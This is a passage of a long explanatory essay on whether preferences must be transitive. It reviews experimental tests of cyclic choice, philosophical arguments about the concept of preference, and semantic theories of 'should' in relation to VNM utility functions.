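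Later experiments gave another reason to doubt regret theory. *Risky decision making* (2016) reports that researchers looked for the cycles the theory predicts and did not find them, even in an experiment where a general model that includes regret theory implied that some had to occur. The paper adds that such failures count against particular theories of cyclic preferences but don't establish that people always satisfy transitivity.

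### Winning more often

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around a fact about probability called the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox. Suppose that three lotteries each have three equally likely prizes, and that we draw from each separately:

- A pays $2, $4 or $9
- B pays $1, $6 or $8
- C pays $3, $5 or $7

A pays more than B in five of the nine possible combinations of prizes, B pays more than C in five of nine, and C pays more than A in five of nine. Someone who always takes the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, although all three pay $5 on average.

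Butler and Pogrebna tested 100 people on 11 sets of three lotteries and found cycles in their choices that they thought transitive preferences with randomness could not explain. As Alós-Ferrer and colleagues recount, the psychologist Michael Birnbaum replied that the choices could come from people whose transitive preferences vary and who also make mistakes. Tests of weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality each allow for only some kinds of variation, so varying preferences combined with mistakes can violate both conditions.

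Birnbaum's own method, the true-and-error model, estimates how often people make mistakes from their answers to questions asked twice in one session. It assumes that their preferences stay the same during a session but can change between sessions. Suppose someone prefers x to y, y to z and x to z, and makes a mistake on 10% of choices. The chance that they choose x over y, y over z and z over x is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 8%. The chance that they do so twice in a session is less than 1%. For someone who has those cyclic preferences and makes mistakes at the same rate, the chances are about 73% and 53%. A cycle that someone often repeats within a session is therefore much better evidence of intransitive preferences than a single cycle.

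Birnbaum (2021) applied the method to 22 people, using four sets of three lotteries that followed Butler and Pogrebna's design. Each person faced every choice problem 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. Most were consistent with transitivity, but seven showed significant evidence of intransitive preferences at least part of the time. This is some of the best evidence for cyclic preferences, because the method allows for both mistakes and changes of mind. One reason for caution is that, in test questions where one option was plainly worse, five of the 22 picked it more than half the time.

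The same method has also counted against cycles. *Risky decision making* tested three lotteries:

| Lottery | $96 | $90 | $14 | $12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | – | 5% | 5% |
| B | 90% | – | – | 10% |
| C | 85% | 5% | – | 10% |

Gamble A is better than gamble B because it offers a 5% chance of $14 instead of a 5% chance of $12. B is better than gamble C because it offers a 5% chance of $96 instead of a 5% chance of $90. But many undergraduates choose C over A, perhaps because C has two large prizes and A has two small ones. If they also notice the simpler improvements, they should prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In a test of this prediction, many participants chose C over A, as in earlier studies, but the true-and-error model indicated that very few, if any, had cyclic preferences.

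### Using the time that people take

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used both people's choices and the time each choice took to try to distinguish cyclic preferences from noise, without assuming any particular model of noise. They first circulated the work as a University of Zurich working paper in 2022, and the 2024 version is a Lancaster University working paper.

In this model, a two-argument preference function v(x, y) is positive when the person prefers x to y. On each occasion, the person acts on v(x, y) plus some noise, choosing x if the total is positive and y if it is negative. The noise can have any distribution, and the distribution can differ from pair to pair, as long as the noise averages zero and leaves no gaps in the range of possible totals. The crucial assumption is that people choose faster when the total is further from zero. Many experiments support the general idea that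 easier choices take less time.

Their theorem gives a condition under which the data reveal that x is at least as good as y. For every length of time t,

p(x,y) × F(x,y)(t) ≥ p(y,x) × F(y,x)(t)

F(x,y)(t) is the proportion of the person's choices of x over y that took no longer than t. For every deadline t, the person must have chosen x within it at least as often as y. If the person chose x more often than y within some deadline, the preference is strict.

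The condition works because fast choices come from totals far from zero. If it holds for every deadline, then for any positive number s, the total is at least as likely to be above s as to be below −s. The average total is therefore not negative. Since the noise averages zero, this average is v(x, y), so v(x, y) is not negative.

If someone's utilities vary from one occasion to the next, v(x, y) is the average utility of x minus the average utility of y, and such differences can't produce a cycle. So if the assumption about speed is correct, neither mistakes nor changing utilities can explain a cycle that the condition reveals.

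Two people from an experiment that Tobias Kalenscher and colleagues published in 2010 show how the test works. The lotteries resembled Tversky's, with prizes about 100 times as large in an experimental currency:

| Lottery | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 29% | $500 |
| y₂ | 32% | $475 |
| y₃ | 35% | $450 |
| y₄ | 38% | $425 |
| y₅ | 41% | $400 |

Participant 26 chose y₁ over y₂ 55% of the time, y₂ over y₃ 80% of the time and y₃ over y₁ 60% of the time. These choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, but the condition on response times failed for the last pair, so the result was inconclusive. Participant 27 chose y₅ over y₄ 65% of the time, y₄ over y₃ 90% of the time and y₃ over y₅ 60% of the time. The condition held for all three pairs, so Alós-Ferrer and colleagues counted this as a cyclic preference.

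They applied the test to Kalenscher's data and to a data set that Clintin Davis-Stober and colleagues published in 2015. In the results below, a loop is a series of lotteries that starts and ends with the same lottery, whether or not the person's preferences follow it. They could judge a loop only if the condition revealed a preference within every pair in it.

| | Davis-Stober and colleagues | Kalenscher and colleagues |
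|---|---|---|
| Participants | 60 | 30 |
| Repetitions of each pair | 12 in each of 4 conditions | 20 |
| Average share of loops that could be judged | 20.82% | 54.25% |
| Average share of judged loops that violated transitivity | 19.24% | 13.83% |
| Median share of judged loops that violated transitivity | 19.69% | 9.09% |
| Range across participants | 2.25% to 40% | 0% to 50% |

The 19.69% and 9.09% are medians across participants, meaning that half the participants had violations in at least that share of the loops that could be judged. Multiplying the averages suggests that the test established violations in roughly 4% of all loops in the first data set and 7.5% in the second. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound, because the loops they couldn't judge may also contain cyclic preferences.

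A simpler check, using response times, also suggested that violations of weak stochastic transitivity weren't mostly mistakes. If they were, they should usually include at least one slow choice. But in 54% of the violations in the first data set and 90% of those in the second, the person's average time on every pair was faster than their median. The share of revealed violations also didn't differ significantly between the first and second halves of the sessions, so tiredness or boredom alone is unlikely to explain the cyclic choices.

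In the most frequent cycles, people accepted a series of small trade-offs but refused the large one they added up to. For example, participant 27 twice accepted a $25 smaller prize for a 3-point better chance of winning, but then gave up a 6-point better chance for a $50 larger prize. Tversky predicted cycles in the opposite direction, with his participants choosing the larger prize when the lotteries were close. A lexicographic semiorder could produce participant 27's cycle if the person compared the prizes first and the chances second.

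Alós-Ferrer and colleagues go too far in claiming that their approach settles the debate. Suppose that the time Jim's advisor takes to choose has the same distribution whichever building she has come from and whichever place she picks. By any deadline, she will have chosen the alumni centre over the library twice as often as the reverse, and the same two-to-one ratio will hold for the other two pairs in her cycle. The test would then reveal a cyclic preference, even though her ranking is transitive every day.

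The theorem excludes this case by assuming that people choose faster when the difference in utility is larger. On Wednesdays the library is her first choice and the alumni centre her last, so she should pick the library especially fast. On Mondays and Fridays the two are adjacent in her ranking, so she should pick the alumni centre more slowly. People are well known to be slower on average when a choice is harder, but it is less clear that their speed tracks utility closely enough to rule out changing rankings.

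The theorem also applies to a person's true probabilities of choosing each option, which the researchers must estimate from a limited number of choices. Participant 27 chose y₃ over y₅ 60% of the time, or about 12 times out of 20. A fair coin lands heads at least 12 times in 20 about a quarter of the time. The response times provide extra information, but a single cycle like this one is still weak evidence.

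### Preference reversals

In the early 1970s Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a different kind of inconsistency. They compared lotteries with a high chance of a moderate prize, called P-bets, and lotteries with a low chance of a large prize, called $-bets. Many people chose the P-bet, but many of those same people said the $-bet was worth more money to them.

This looks like a cycle. Suppose someone chooses the P-bet over the $-bet, but says that the P-bet is worth $8 and the $-bet is worth $10. If we take all of these answers as preferences, then

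P-bet ≻ $-bet ∼ $10 ≻ $8 ∼ P-bet

and the P-bet is better than itself. But this chain combines two kinds of answer. The person may rank the bets one way when choosing and another way when putting a price on them, while being transitive within each task. Preference reversals are therefore evidence of intransitive preferences only if both tasks measure the same preferences.

Noise could also cause preference reversals. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) points out that even people with stable preferences needn't give the same answers in both tasks, because one task may be noisier than the other. Suppose everyone prefers the P-bet, and their choices reflect this 90% of the time but their valuations only 60% of the time. If the errors are independent, 36% of people will choose the P-bet but put a higher value on the $-bet, while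 only 6% will do the opposite. These errors would produce the usual pattern of reversals without anyone's preferences changing.

O'Donoghue and colleagues analysed 323 earlier experiments and 424 from recent studies that collected both choices and valuations from the same people. In about 70% to 80% of the experiments, people seemed more cautious when choosing than when valuing. But 80% to 90% of the experiments were statistically consistent with stable preferences, once the analysis allowed for noise and for differences between people.

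The recent studies also allowed O'Donoghue and colleagues to run a stricter test, comparing each person's choices with that person's own valuations. Assuming that preferences and noise are normally distributed, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groupings of the data. People were more cautious in choices than in valuations when comparing a sure sum with a two-outcome lottery, but more cautious in valuations when the lottery had three outcomes. There was no consistent difference when both options were two-outcome lotteries.

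Choosing and valuing do seem to give different results, although not in the way researchers had believed since the 1970s. O'Donoghue and colleagues note that their assumptions about noise could also explain this result. Either way, the stricter test compares two ways of measuring preferences, and a difference between them doesn't show that someone's choices alone would form a cycle.

### Pooled choices

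Researchers often don't have enough choices from each person to estimate how often that person prefers one option to another, so they combine everyone's answers. But the combined answers can form a cycle even if no individual's preferences do, for example if people are split equally among the three rankings of Jim's advisor.

*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si 2026) gives a real example of how pooled data can mislead, though the example doesn't contain a cycle. In an experiment on snacks, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61% of the time. If one person had made all these choices, and chose more consistently when the difference in utility was larger, they should have picked KitKat over Fruit Snacks at least 84% of the time. The 61% figure might suggest that KitKat and Fruit Snacks are hard to compare.

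But the figures also fit a population in which everyone has a fixed ranking and never makes a mistake:

| Share of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat ≻ M&M's ≻ Fruit Snacks |
| 23% | Fruit Snacks ≻ KitKat ≻ M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit Snacks ≻ M&M's ≻ KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat ≻ Fruit Snacks ≻ M&M's |

Si developed a test for whether differences between people are enough to explain such patterns. Those differences explained the data well in both the snack experiment and one where people judged how similar images were. Proportions pooled across people therefore can't establish that individuals have cyclic preferences, or even that they find some pairs harder to compare than others.

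### Where cycles are common

Most of the evidence comes from a narrow range of tasks. About a fifth to a quarter of participants, depending on the condition, showed strong Bayesian evidence against transitivity on versions of Tversky's lotteries. Birnbaum found evidence of cycles for seven of 22 people on lotteries that followed Butler and Pogrebna's design. These rates are likely to be higher than those for everyday choices, because the experimenters picked options that might produce cycles.

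*How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (Amster, Akirav et al., 2025) used a task that wasn't designed to produce intransitive choices. People in Israel said how they would ideally divide a public budget among three areas, then chose between pairs of other budgets. In one poll, participants compared every pair in four groups of three budgets. Of the 76 who passed the attention checks, 69 (91%) made transitive choices in all four groups. If they had chosen at random, about 32% would have done so.

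One participant who made a cycle chose a split of 25–50–25 over 42–32–26, and 42–32–26 over 25–32–43, but chose 25–32–43 over 25–50–25. Since people saw each pair only once, we can't tell whether this was an intransitive preference or a mistake. Even if all 76 people had transitive preferences, mistakes on about 2.5% of the questions would produce seven people with at least one cycle.

The same people were less consistent in another respect. The first group consisted of three lopsided budgets, and the other groups mixed these with the participant's ideal budget in different proportions. On many simple theories of how people evaluate budgets, participants should have ranked the mixtures in every group in the same order as the original three budgets, but only 26 of the 76 did. This doesn't violate transitivity, because the budgets in each group were different, but it does mean that people can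 have transitive preferences that are hard to describe with a simple utility function.

The way options are presented also seems to affect whether people's preferences are transitive. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports three experiments, one of them a preregistered replication, on options with several attributes. Each choice appeared on a single display, and the analysis used the kind of statistical method Regenwetter and colleagues had recommended. Some people still violated transitivity, but far fewer did when the display made it easier to combine each option's attributes into an overall impression. This fits Tversky's idea that cycles arise when people compare options one attribute at a time. If so, the same person may have cyclic preferences when the options are shown in one format and transitive preferences in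 another.

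## Whether the concept of preference requires transitivity

Some people think that no experiment could ever find a cyclic preference, because nothing that runs in a cycle counts as a preference. On this view, Maurice makes cyclic choices, but to say that he has cyclic preferences makes no more sense than to say that three sticks are each longer than the next in a circle. People who hold this view often add that anyone with preferences must have a VNM utility function, and some say the same about anyone to whom the word "should" applies. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

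1. Preferences are transitive because of what "preference" means.
2. Preferences also satisfy completeness, continuity and independence.
3. So, by the VNM theorem, anyone who has preferences over lotteries has a VNM utility function.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it doesn't give Maurice a utility function. If the first premise is true, he has no preferences among home, Rome and the mountains, so there is nothing for a utility function to represent. To give him a utility function, we would have to add that he has transitive preferences that his choices don't reflect, and then find out what they are.

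### Preference and length

Davidson's comparison of preference with length is the best-known support for the first premise. If we compared three rods and found the first longer than the second, the second longer than the third, and the third longer than the first, we would conclude that we had misread something or that one of the rods had expanded. We wouldn't conclude that "longer than" is intransitive, because then we would no longer know what we were measuring. Davidson thought that we should treat "prefers" in the same way, and interpret what people say and do as expressing transitive preferences.

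His more general reason was that nobody can observe beliefs and desires directly, so we attribute them in groups to make sense of what someone does. If a woman leaves her umbrella at home on a rainy day, she may want to get wet, or not know that it is raining, or have forgotten the umbrella. We choose between these explanations by assuming that the rest of her attitudes roughly fit together. If nothing she did fitted with anything else she did, we would have no grounds for saying that she wanted anything.

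This general argument supports a weaker claim than the first premise. It requires only that most of a person's attitudes cohere, which allows exceptions, and Davidson himself wrote about people who act against their own better judgement. Maurice can have cyclic preferences among three holidays while thousands of his other preferences cohere.

The comparison with length is stricter, but it assumes that preference is the same kind of relation as length. Butler and Pogrebna's lotteries show that "is likely to pay more than" can form a cycle, even though it is a clear relation between two lotteries. Whether preference is more like "longer than" or "is likely to pay more than" depends on how people compare their options, and the analogy with length can't settle that.

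### Better, taller and preferred

Broome defends a related claim about "better than". He thinks transitivity belongs to the meaning of comparatives in general, so "better than" must be transitive, whatever goodness turns out to be. For example, if Anna is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carla, we know without measuring any of them that Anna is taller than Carla. The same goes for "heavier" and "later".

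Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, reject this because of cases like one in Baumann's *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (2022). A series of painful states begins with three days of severe torture and ends with a very long-lasting hangnail. Each state hurts slightly less than the one before but lasts much longer, and so seems worse. Yet the hangnail seems better than the torture. Anyone who accepts Broome's argument has to reject at least one of these judgements. That may be the right response, since, as Baumann points out, it is doubtful that we can compare the intensity and duration of pain as precisely as these judgements require.

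Suppose Broome is right about "better". "Prefers" is a verb, not a comparative adjective, but we can turn it into a comparative by saying that Maurice likes home more than Rome. If this means that he has one amount of liking for home and a smaller amount for Rome, his preferences must be transitive, because "greater than" is a transitive relation between amounts.

Baumann denies that people have such amounts. He thinks the strength of a desire for an option only makes sense in comparison with other options, and that to want something is already to prefer having it to not having it. This is a reason to doubt the paraphrase, but it doesn't show that preferences can form cycles. We also measure length by comparing objects, and those comparisons are transitive.

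A better reason to resist the argument is that preferences are attitudes. "Taller than" is transitive, but "looks taller to Maurice than" needn't be. If he sees Anna, Ben and Carla two at a time on uneven ground, he may judge Anna taller than Ben, Ben taller than Carla, and Carla taller than Anna. His judgements are inconsistent, but he has still made them. Likewise, if to prefer x to y is to judge that x is better than y, Broome's argument implies that someone with cyclic preferences has made inconsistent judgements, but not that nobody has such preferences.

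### Preferences as dispositions to choose

On the revealed-preference view, to prefer x to y is to be disposed to choose x when offered the two. Three destinations make three pairs, and a person's dispositions about two of the pairs don't logically imply anything about the third. A simple machine could have all three of Maurice's dispositions if it followed a table that listed a choice for each pair. Denying that this machine has preferences requires a richer concept of preference than choice, so economists who define preference by choice can't make this objection.

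The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1964 that cyclic preferences are logically inconsistent. Suppose someone claims to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and picks, say, A when offered all three. According to Tullock, they must then prefer A to C, which contradicts their claim.

Baumann replies that preference is a relation between two options, and that any preference among three rests on preferences between pairs. He even doubts that anyone could work out which of three options is best in any other way. His argument doesn't need to go that far. Picking A from A, B and C doesn't imply that the person would pick A from just A and C. That inference requires an extra condition on choice, though we usually expect people to meet it. Maurice violates this condition if he picks Rome from all three options, because he picks home when the only options are home and Rome.

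### Fred's lunch

In Baumann's main example, a man called Fred sets out to buy a slice of pizza for $2. On the way he remembers that he can get a whole plate of spaghetti for $4. An extra $2 hardly matters to him, so he heads for the spaghetti. Then he thinks of a trattoria that serves saltimbocca, a veal dish, for $6. He likes it much more than spaghetti, and the extra $2 again hardly matters. But when he compares the saltimbocca with the pizza, the $4 difference does matter to him, so he goes back to his original plan.

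Baumann gives each option an advantage or disadvantage in taste and in price, and adds the two:

| Fred prefers | To | Taste | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti | Pizza | 0.3 | −0.001 | 0.299 |
| Saltimbocca | Spaghetti | 0.3 | −0.001 | 0.299 |
| Pizza | Saltimbocca | −0.6 | 0.799 | 0.199 |

This is a case of Tversky's additive difference model. In these figures $4 counts 799 times as much as $2, which is implausible for anyone, but the cycle only requires $2 to count for less than 0.3 and $4 to count for more than 0.6. With 0.29 and 0.61, all three totals are 0.01 and Fred's preferences still form a cycle.

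Baumann sees no reason not to call Fred's three comparisons preferences. We understand each of them, and Fred could explain them himself. Nurmi makes a similar point about experiments on choice in *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*: people often depart from utility maximisation, and their departures make intuitive sense. If "cyclic preference" were a contradiction in terms, like "married bachelor", we couldn't make sense of Fred at all.

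A defender of the first premise could say that Fred's preferences changed while he was walking. Baumann assumes that they didn't, and says that we might have independent evidence for this. We can ask Fred about all three pairs again the same afternoon, just as we can check whether one of the rods was lying in the sun. If he keeps giving the same answers, a change of taste becomes a poor explanation. Anyone who still insists on that explanation, merely because Fred's preferences would otherwise be cyclic, is assuming the premise that the example is supposed to test. Baumann notes that Davidson discussed a similar example in 1985 and drew a very different conclusion from it.

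Baumann does accept a limited version of the premise. He thinks that transitivity is built into the concept of a preference based on a single criterion. In one example, a man called Kurt cares only about taste, and he prefers a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach, and a peach to a banana. We can't explain this cycle as we explained Fred's, because Kurt isn't weighing one consideration against another. Baumann thinks that if Kurt does have these preferences, the best explanation is that Kurt is irrational.

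These two claims are hard to combine. If the concept of a one-criterion preference excludes cycles, Kurt doesn't have the preferences, so he can't be irrational for having them. Anyone who says both that cyclic preferences are impossible and that rational people avoid them has the same problem, because a rule against cyclic preferences is useful only if somebody could break it.

### The self-torturer

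In 1990 the philosopher Warren Quinn published a puzzle about a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. The device has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the man can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each week he may move up one setting in return for $10,000, but he can never move down. He always prefers to move up, since he gets $10,000 for a change he can't feel. But at setting 1,000 he is in such pain that he would gladly return all the money to be back at 0. So he prefers each setting to the one before it, but prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000.

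Baumann has a milder version, in which a woman who likes a little sugar in her coffee gets one cent for every grain. She can't taste a single grain, so she always prefers the cup with one more grain and one more cent. But the idea of coffee with 10,000 grains disgusts her so much that she would rather have one grain and one cent than 10,000 grains and $100.

The objection that the self-torturer has miscalculated assumes that every step harms him and that these harms add up to the total harm. By setting 1,000 he has received $10 million, or $10,000 per step. If avoiding the pain is worth more than $10 million to him, then the average harm per step is worth more than $10,000, so at least one step must do more harm than the payment makes up for. But if a step harms him only as much as he can feel, then each step does no harm, and the sum is zero. Someone who insists that the harms must add up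 to the total is assuming that the self-torturer's preferences about pain come from a utility function.

The critics have a second argument that doesn't make this assumption. The man may be able to tell two neighbouring settings apart indirectly. Perhaps he can't distinguish 500 from either 480 or 501, but can distinguish 480 from 501. That would give him his own evidence that the step from 500 to 501 changes how he feels, and he might decide to stop there. Baumann mentions that Alex Voorhoeve and Ken Binmore, who took up Quinn's puzzle in 2006, also disagree with this kind of argument for intransitivity.

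Both objections are about whether the man's preferences are sensible. The critics want him to change his mind about at least one step, so they accept that he now prefers to take it, which is enough to count against the first premise.

### Separate parts of the mind

Another reply to the first premise supposes that the mind consists of several modules, each of which reacts to different features of a choice. Often one module determines the choice before the person has thought about it. A slower, more deliberate process sometimes steps in, for instance when the person is about to lose money through a cycle of trades. This person's quick preferences form cycles, and their choices depend on which options come up first, but deliberation protects them from serious losses. It would be odd to say that they have no preferences.

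Maurice could easily be such a person, with boredom, fear and pride each deciding one of his three choices.

Defenders of a hidden utility function compare someone who chooses inconsistently to a chess program that makes some moves by crude rules, such as giving check whenever it can, and others by searching ten moves ahead. Many of its moves aren't the best available, but its single goal is still to win. They argue that inconsistent choices likewise show that people pursue their goals badly, not that their goals are inconsistent.

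The chess program is a fair example of a consistent goal with inconsistent play. But we know its goal from its design and the rules of chess, so we can call a move a mistake without first assuming that all its moves serve one purpose. We would need similar evidence for Maurice. If he always settled on home after thinking for a long time, we could treat home as his real first choice and his other choices as mistakes.

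Deliberation that only prevents losses doesn't provide this evidence. Suppose a travel agent charges Maurice a small fee for each change of booking, and he allows himself two changes before he notices the pattern and stops. If he starts with home, he switches to the mountains and then to Rome. If he starts with Rome, he ends up with the mountains, and if he starts with the mountains, he ends up at home. He never loses more than two fees, but where he spends his holiday depends entirely on his first booking. Someone with a fixed ranking who received the same offers would not end up in three different places.

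### Approximately transitive preferences

Most people's choices are mostly transitive, so a defender can make the weaker claim that perhaps people have approximately transitive preferences and, to the same degree, an approximate utility function. Similarly, tables have lengths even though measurements of length are never perfectly consistent.

It is reasonable to assign an approximate ranking to some people with intransitive preferences. In an example from Regenwetter and colleagues, a person's only cycle among 102 numbered objects is between 0, 1 and 2. Reversing any one of the three preferences in that cycle removes it, so three rankings fit this person equally well. Each matches the person's preferences on 5,150 of the 5,151 pairs, and the rankings differ only in the order of the three worst objects. Picking one and calling it the person's approximate ranking does no harm.

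The same method gives three rankings for Maurice:

- home ≻ Rome ≻ the mountains
- Rome ≻ the mountains ≻ home
- the mountains ≻ home ≻ Rome

Three rankings each fit two of Maurice's three preferences, and each puts a different destination first. If two measurements of a table are 1.99 and 2.01 metres, we can say that the table is about 2 metres long because the measurements are close together. Maurice's rankings do not approximate a common ranking in this way.

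We get a similar result if we take the strength of his preferences into account. In the two-argument function that gave them strengths of 1, 2 and 3, the part that came from a utility function was −1, 0 and 1, and the cyclic part was 2, 2 and 2. Measured by squares, the cyclic part accounts for

(2² + 2² + 2²) / (1² + 2² + 3²) = 12/14

of the total. The closest utility function therefore captures only a seventh of his preferences.

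A utility function can fit almost all of someone's preferences and still be misleading. Baumann's coffee drinker has 9,999 preferences between neighbouring cups, and one between the first cup and the last. A function that always assigns higher utility to the cup with more sugar and more money matches 9,999 of these 10,000 preferences. In the remaining comparison, it ranks the cup that she wouldn't drink for $100 above the other. Whether the approximation is good enough depends on which comparisons we need it for, so we can't judge it by counting how many it gets right.

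The retreat also means giving up the first premise. Preferences that are only approximately transitive are intransitive somewhere, so the concept of preference must allow some intransitivity. A defender could still say that preferences with too many cycles don't count as preferences, which is close to Davidson's general argument. But they would then need to say how many is too many, and one cycle among three holidays is unlikely to be too many.

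### What transitivity leaves out

Suppose that preferences are always transitive after all. The argument still needs completeness, continuity and independence, and none of them follows from transitivity.

Maurice's sister had transitive but incomplete preferences when she could place Rome only between a 30% and a 60% chance of home. Someone who ranks lotteries by the risk of death, and by money only to break ties, has complete and transitive preferences that violate continuity.

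Independence can fail even when the other three axioms hold. Imagine a parent with one sweet and two children, Anna and Ben. The parent doesn't mind which of them gets it, but would rather toss a coin than simply hand it to either. If p is Anna's chance of getting the sweet, we can represent this by giving each lottery the value

V = p × (1 − p)

V assigns 0 to giving the sweet to Anna or to Ben for certain, and ¼ to tossing a fair coin. The parent's preferences are complete and transitive because V puts all the lotteries in order, and they are continuous because V has no jumps. But they violate independence. The parent is indifferent between Anna and Ben getting the sweet, so independence requires that replacing Anna with Ben on one side of the coin make no difference. But that replacement gives Ben the sweet for certain, which the parent likes less than the coin toss.

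It is hard to believe that the concept of preference also contains independence, because people who understand that axiom often reject it. In a discussion of *Against utility functions*, one commenter points out that plenty of apparently intelligent people make choices like those in Allais's example even after someone shows them which axioms they violate. The commenter tentatively blames the axioms. Even if the axioms are right, a defender who claims that the concept of preference contains these axioms as well has to say that these people don't really prefer the certain $2,400 to the gamble, though they have thought about it and keep choosing it.

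The commenter also mentions the Ellsberg paradox. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they were maximising their chance of winning, the first preference would mean that they think black's probability is below 1/3. The second would mean that they think the probability of "red or yellow" is below 2/3, so black's is above 1/3. No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, but they don't form a cycle.

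Strictly speaking, Ellsberg's case is a problem for a different theorem, by the statistician Leonard Savage. As the post *there are no coherence theorems* explains, von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as given, while Savage derives them from the agent's preferences. The case is still relevant to the second premise because people have preferences between bets whose odds they don't know, and the VNM theorem doesn't apply to those preferences until somebody supplies the probabilities.

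Completeness and transitivity are also difficult to hold together as premises because they draw on different ideas of preference. If a preference is a disposition to choose, completeness is almost guaranteed, but nothing stops the dispositions from forming a cycle. If a preference is a considered judgement about which option is better, transitivity is easier to defend, but completeness becomes doubtful because people often haven't reached a judgement. Baumann cites a similar argument by Michael Mandler (2001) that one notion of preference gives us completeness and another transitivity, and that we can't have both at once.

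Someone could avoid all these objections by defining a preference as an attitude that satisfies the four axioms. The conclusion would then be true by definition, and textbooks can use the word this way. But we would have to check whether a person satisfies the axioms before saying that they had any preferences, so we could no longer infer a utility function from the ordinary fact that people prefer some things to others. We would also need a new word for Fred's attitude to spaghetti when he decides that it is worth another $2.

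## Whether "should" presupposes a utility function

People who think that preferences presuppose a utility function sometimes make the same claim about "should". They argue that if it makes sense to say that Maurice should book a hotel, there must be some utility function according to which he should.

The claim that "should" presupposes a utility function could be about language, that the meaning of "should" involves a utility function. It could be about instrumental rationality, that what Maurice should do to get what he wants depends on a utility function that represents his wants. Or it could be about morality, that every duty is a duty to maximise something. These claims need different evidence, since we can't work out whether Maurice has to keep his promises from a theory of what the word means.

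### Ordering possible worlds

Carr's *Deontic Modals Without Decision Theory* describes the standard theory of "should", which the linguist Angelika Kratzer developed in 1981 and 1991. The theory uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could turn out. It takes the worlds compatible with what we know and ranks them by a set of ideals, such as "the journey is cheap". One world is at least as good as another if it meets every ideal the other meets, and a world is among the best if no other world is better. "You should do X" is true exactly when you do X in all of the best worlds.

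If w meets every ideal that v meets, and v meets every ideal that z meets, then w meets every ideal that z meets. The ordering is therefore always transitive, but it is often incomplete. Suppose Maurice's sister wants a cheap, quick and comfortable journey to the airport. The bus is only cheap, the taxi is quick and comfortable, and a horse-drawn carriage is only comfortable. The taxi is better than the carriage, but the bus isn't comparable with either. In the best worlds she takes the bus or the taxi, so she shouldn't take the carriage. If there are no taxis, the carriage is among the best options, so it is no longer true that she shouldn't take it.

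No utility function gives both verdicts. When all three options are available, the bus and the taxi would need equal utilities and the carriage a lower one, but when only the bus and the carriage are available, those two would need equal utilities. So Kratzer's theory requires transitivity but not completeness. It doesn't involve lotteries, so it doesn't require continuity or independence either.

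A set of ideals can never produce Maurice's cycle. If we used his cycle as the ordering anyway, no world would be among the best, so no best world could make a "should" sentence false. Every such sentence would be true, including both "Maurice should go to Rome" and "Maurice should stay at home." Kratzer's theory would have to change to cover cyclic preferences, but the change needn't introduce a utility function. Cariani (2016), in *Deontic Modals and Probabilities*, describes a theory by Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane that uses a function instead of an ordering. The function picks a set of worlds for each body of information, and "you should do X" is true when you do X in all of those worlds.

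### Taking uncertainty into account

Kolodny and MacFarlane were responding to cases in which people don't know what their options will lead to. In Carr's version, either envelope A or envelope B contains $10, you have no idea which, and the other is empty. Envelope C contains $9. You want as much money as possible. Three pieces of advice all seem correct:

- You should take C.
- If the $10 is in A, you should take A.
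- If the $10 is in B, you should take B.

In Kratzer's theory they can't all be true. If you should take C, then you take C in every best world. In each of these worlds, the $10 is in A or B. If it is in A, that world is still among the best when we suppose that the $10 is in A, because the supposition removes some of its rivals but doesn't change how the remaining worlds compare. You take C in that world, so the advice about A is false. If the $10 is in B, the same reasoning makes the advice about B false.

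Expected-value theories make all three true. In one version that Cariani discusses, "you should do X" is true exactly when X has a higher expected value than the relevant alternatives, with the probabilities and values supplied by context. If value is measured in dollars, A and B each have an expected value of 5, and C has 9. When we suppose that the $10 is in A, A's expected value rises to 10 and B's falls to 0, so you should take A. Cariani lists Lou Goble (1996) and Daniel Lassiter (2011) among those who developed such theories. Frank Jackson defended a similar formula in 1991 as an account of what people morally ought to do.

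These theories need nearly everything that a VNM utility function provides. Every option has an expected value, so all options are comparable, and the sizes of the gaps between values matter. If we valued $0, $9 and $10 at 0, 4 and 10, the amounts would stay in the same order, but A would have an expected value of 5 and C would have 4, so it would no longer be true that you should take C. LINGUIST List's *Cognitive Science; Pragmatics; Semantics*, a review of Lassiter's 2017 book, describes how he uses expected value to put "good" on an interval scale, which lets us compare such gaps.

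In *‘Ought’*, Finlay argues that Kratzer's ordering was a mistake. On his own account, as Cariani summarises it, you should do X if you are more likely to have done X than any relevant alternative, given that some end comes about.

| Theory | "You should do X" is true when | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Kratzer | You do X in all the best worlds | A transitive ordering, which may be incomplete |
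| Kolodny and MacFarlane | You do X in all the worlds that the function picks | A function from information to sets of worlds |
| Finlay | X is the most likely option, given the end | An end and probabilities |
| Goble and Lassiter | X has a higher expected value than the alternatives | Probabilities, and a value for each world on an interval scale |

### How people use the word

Some evidence favours theories that include probabilities. Carr varies the envelope case so that you are 97% confident that the $10 is in A. A's expected value is now $9.70, and it seems you should take it. In 2011 Cariani, Magdalena Kaufmann and Stefan Kaufmann proposed a theory without probabilities, which ranks options by the ideals they guarantee. It gives the right result for the original envelopes, because C guarantees $9 while A and B guarantee nothing. But A still guarantees nothing when you are 97% confident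 that it holds the $10, so on this theory you should still take C.

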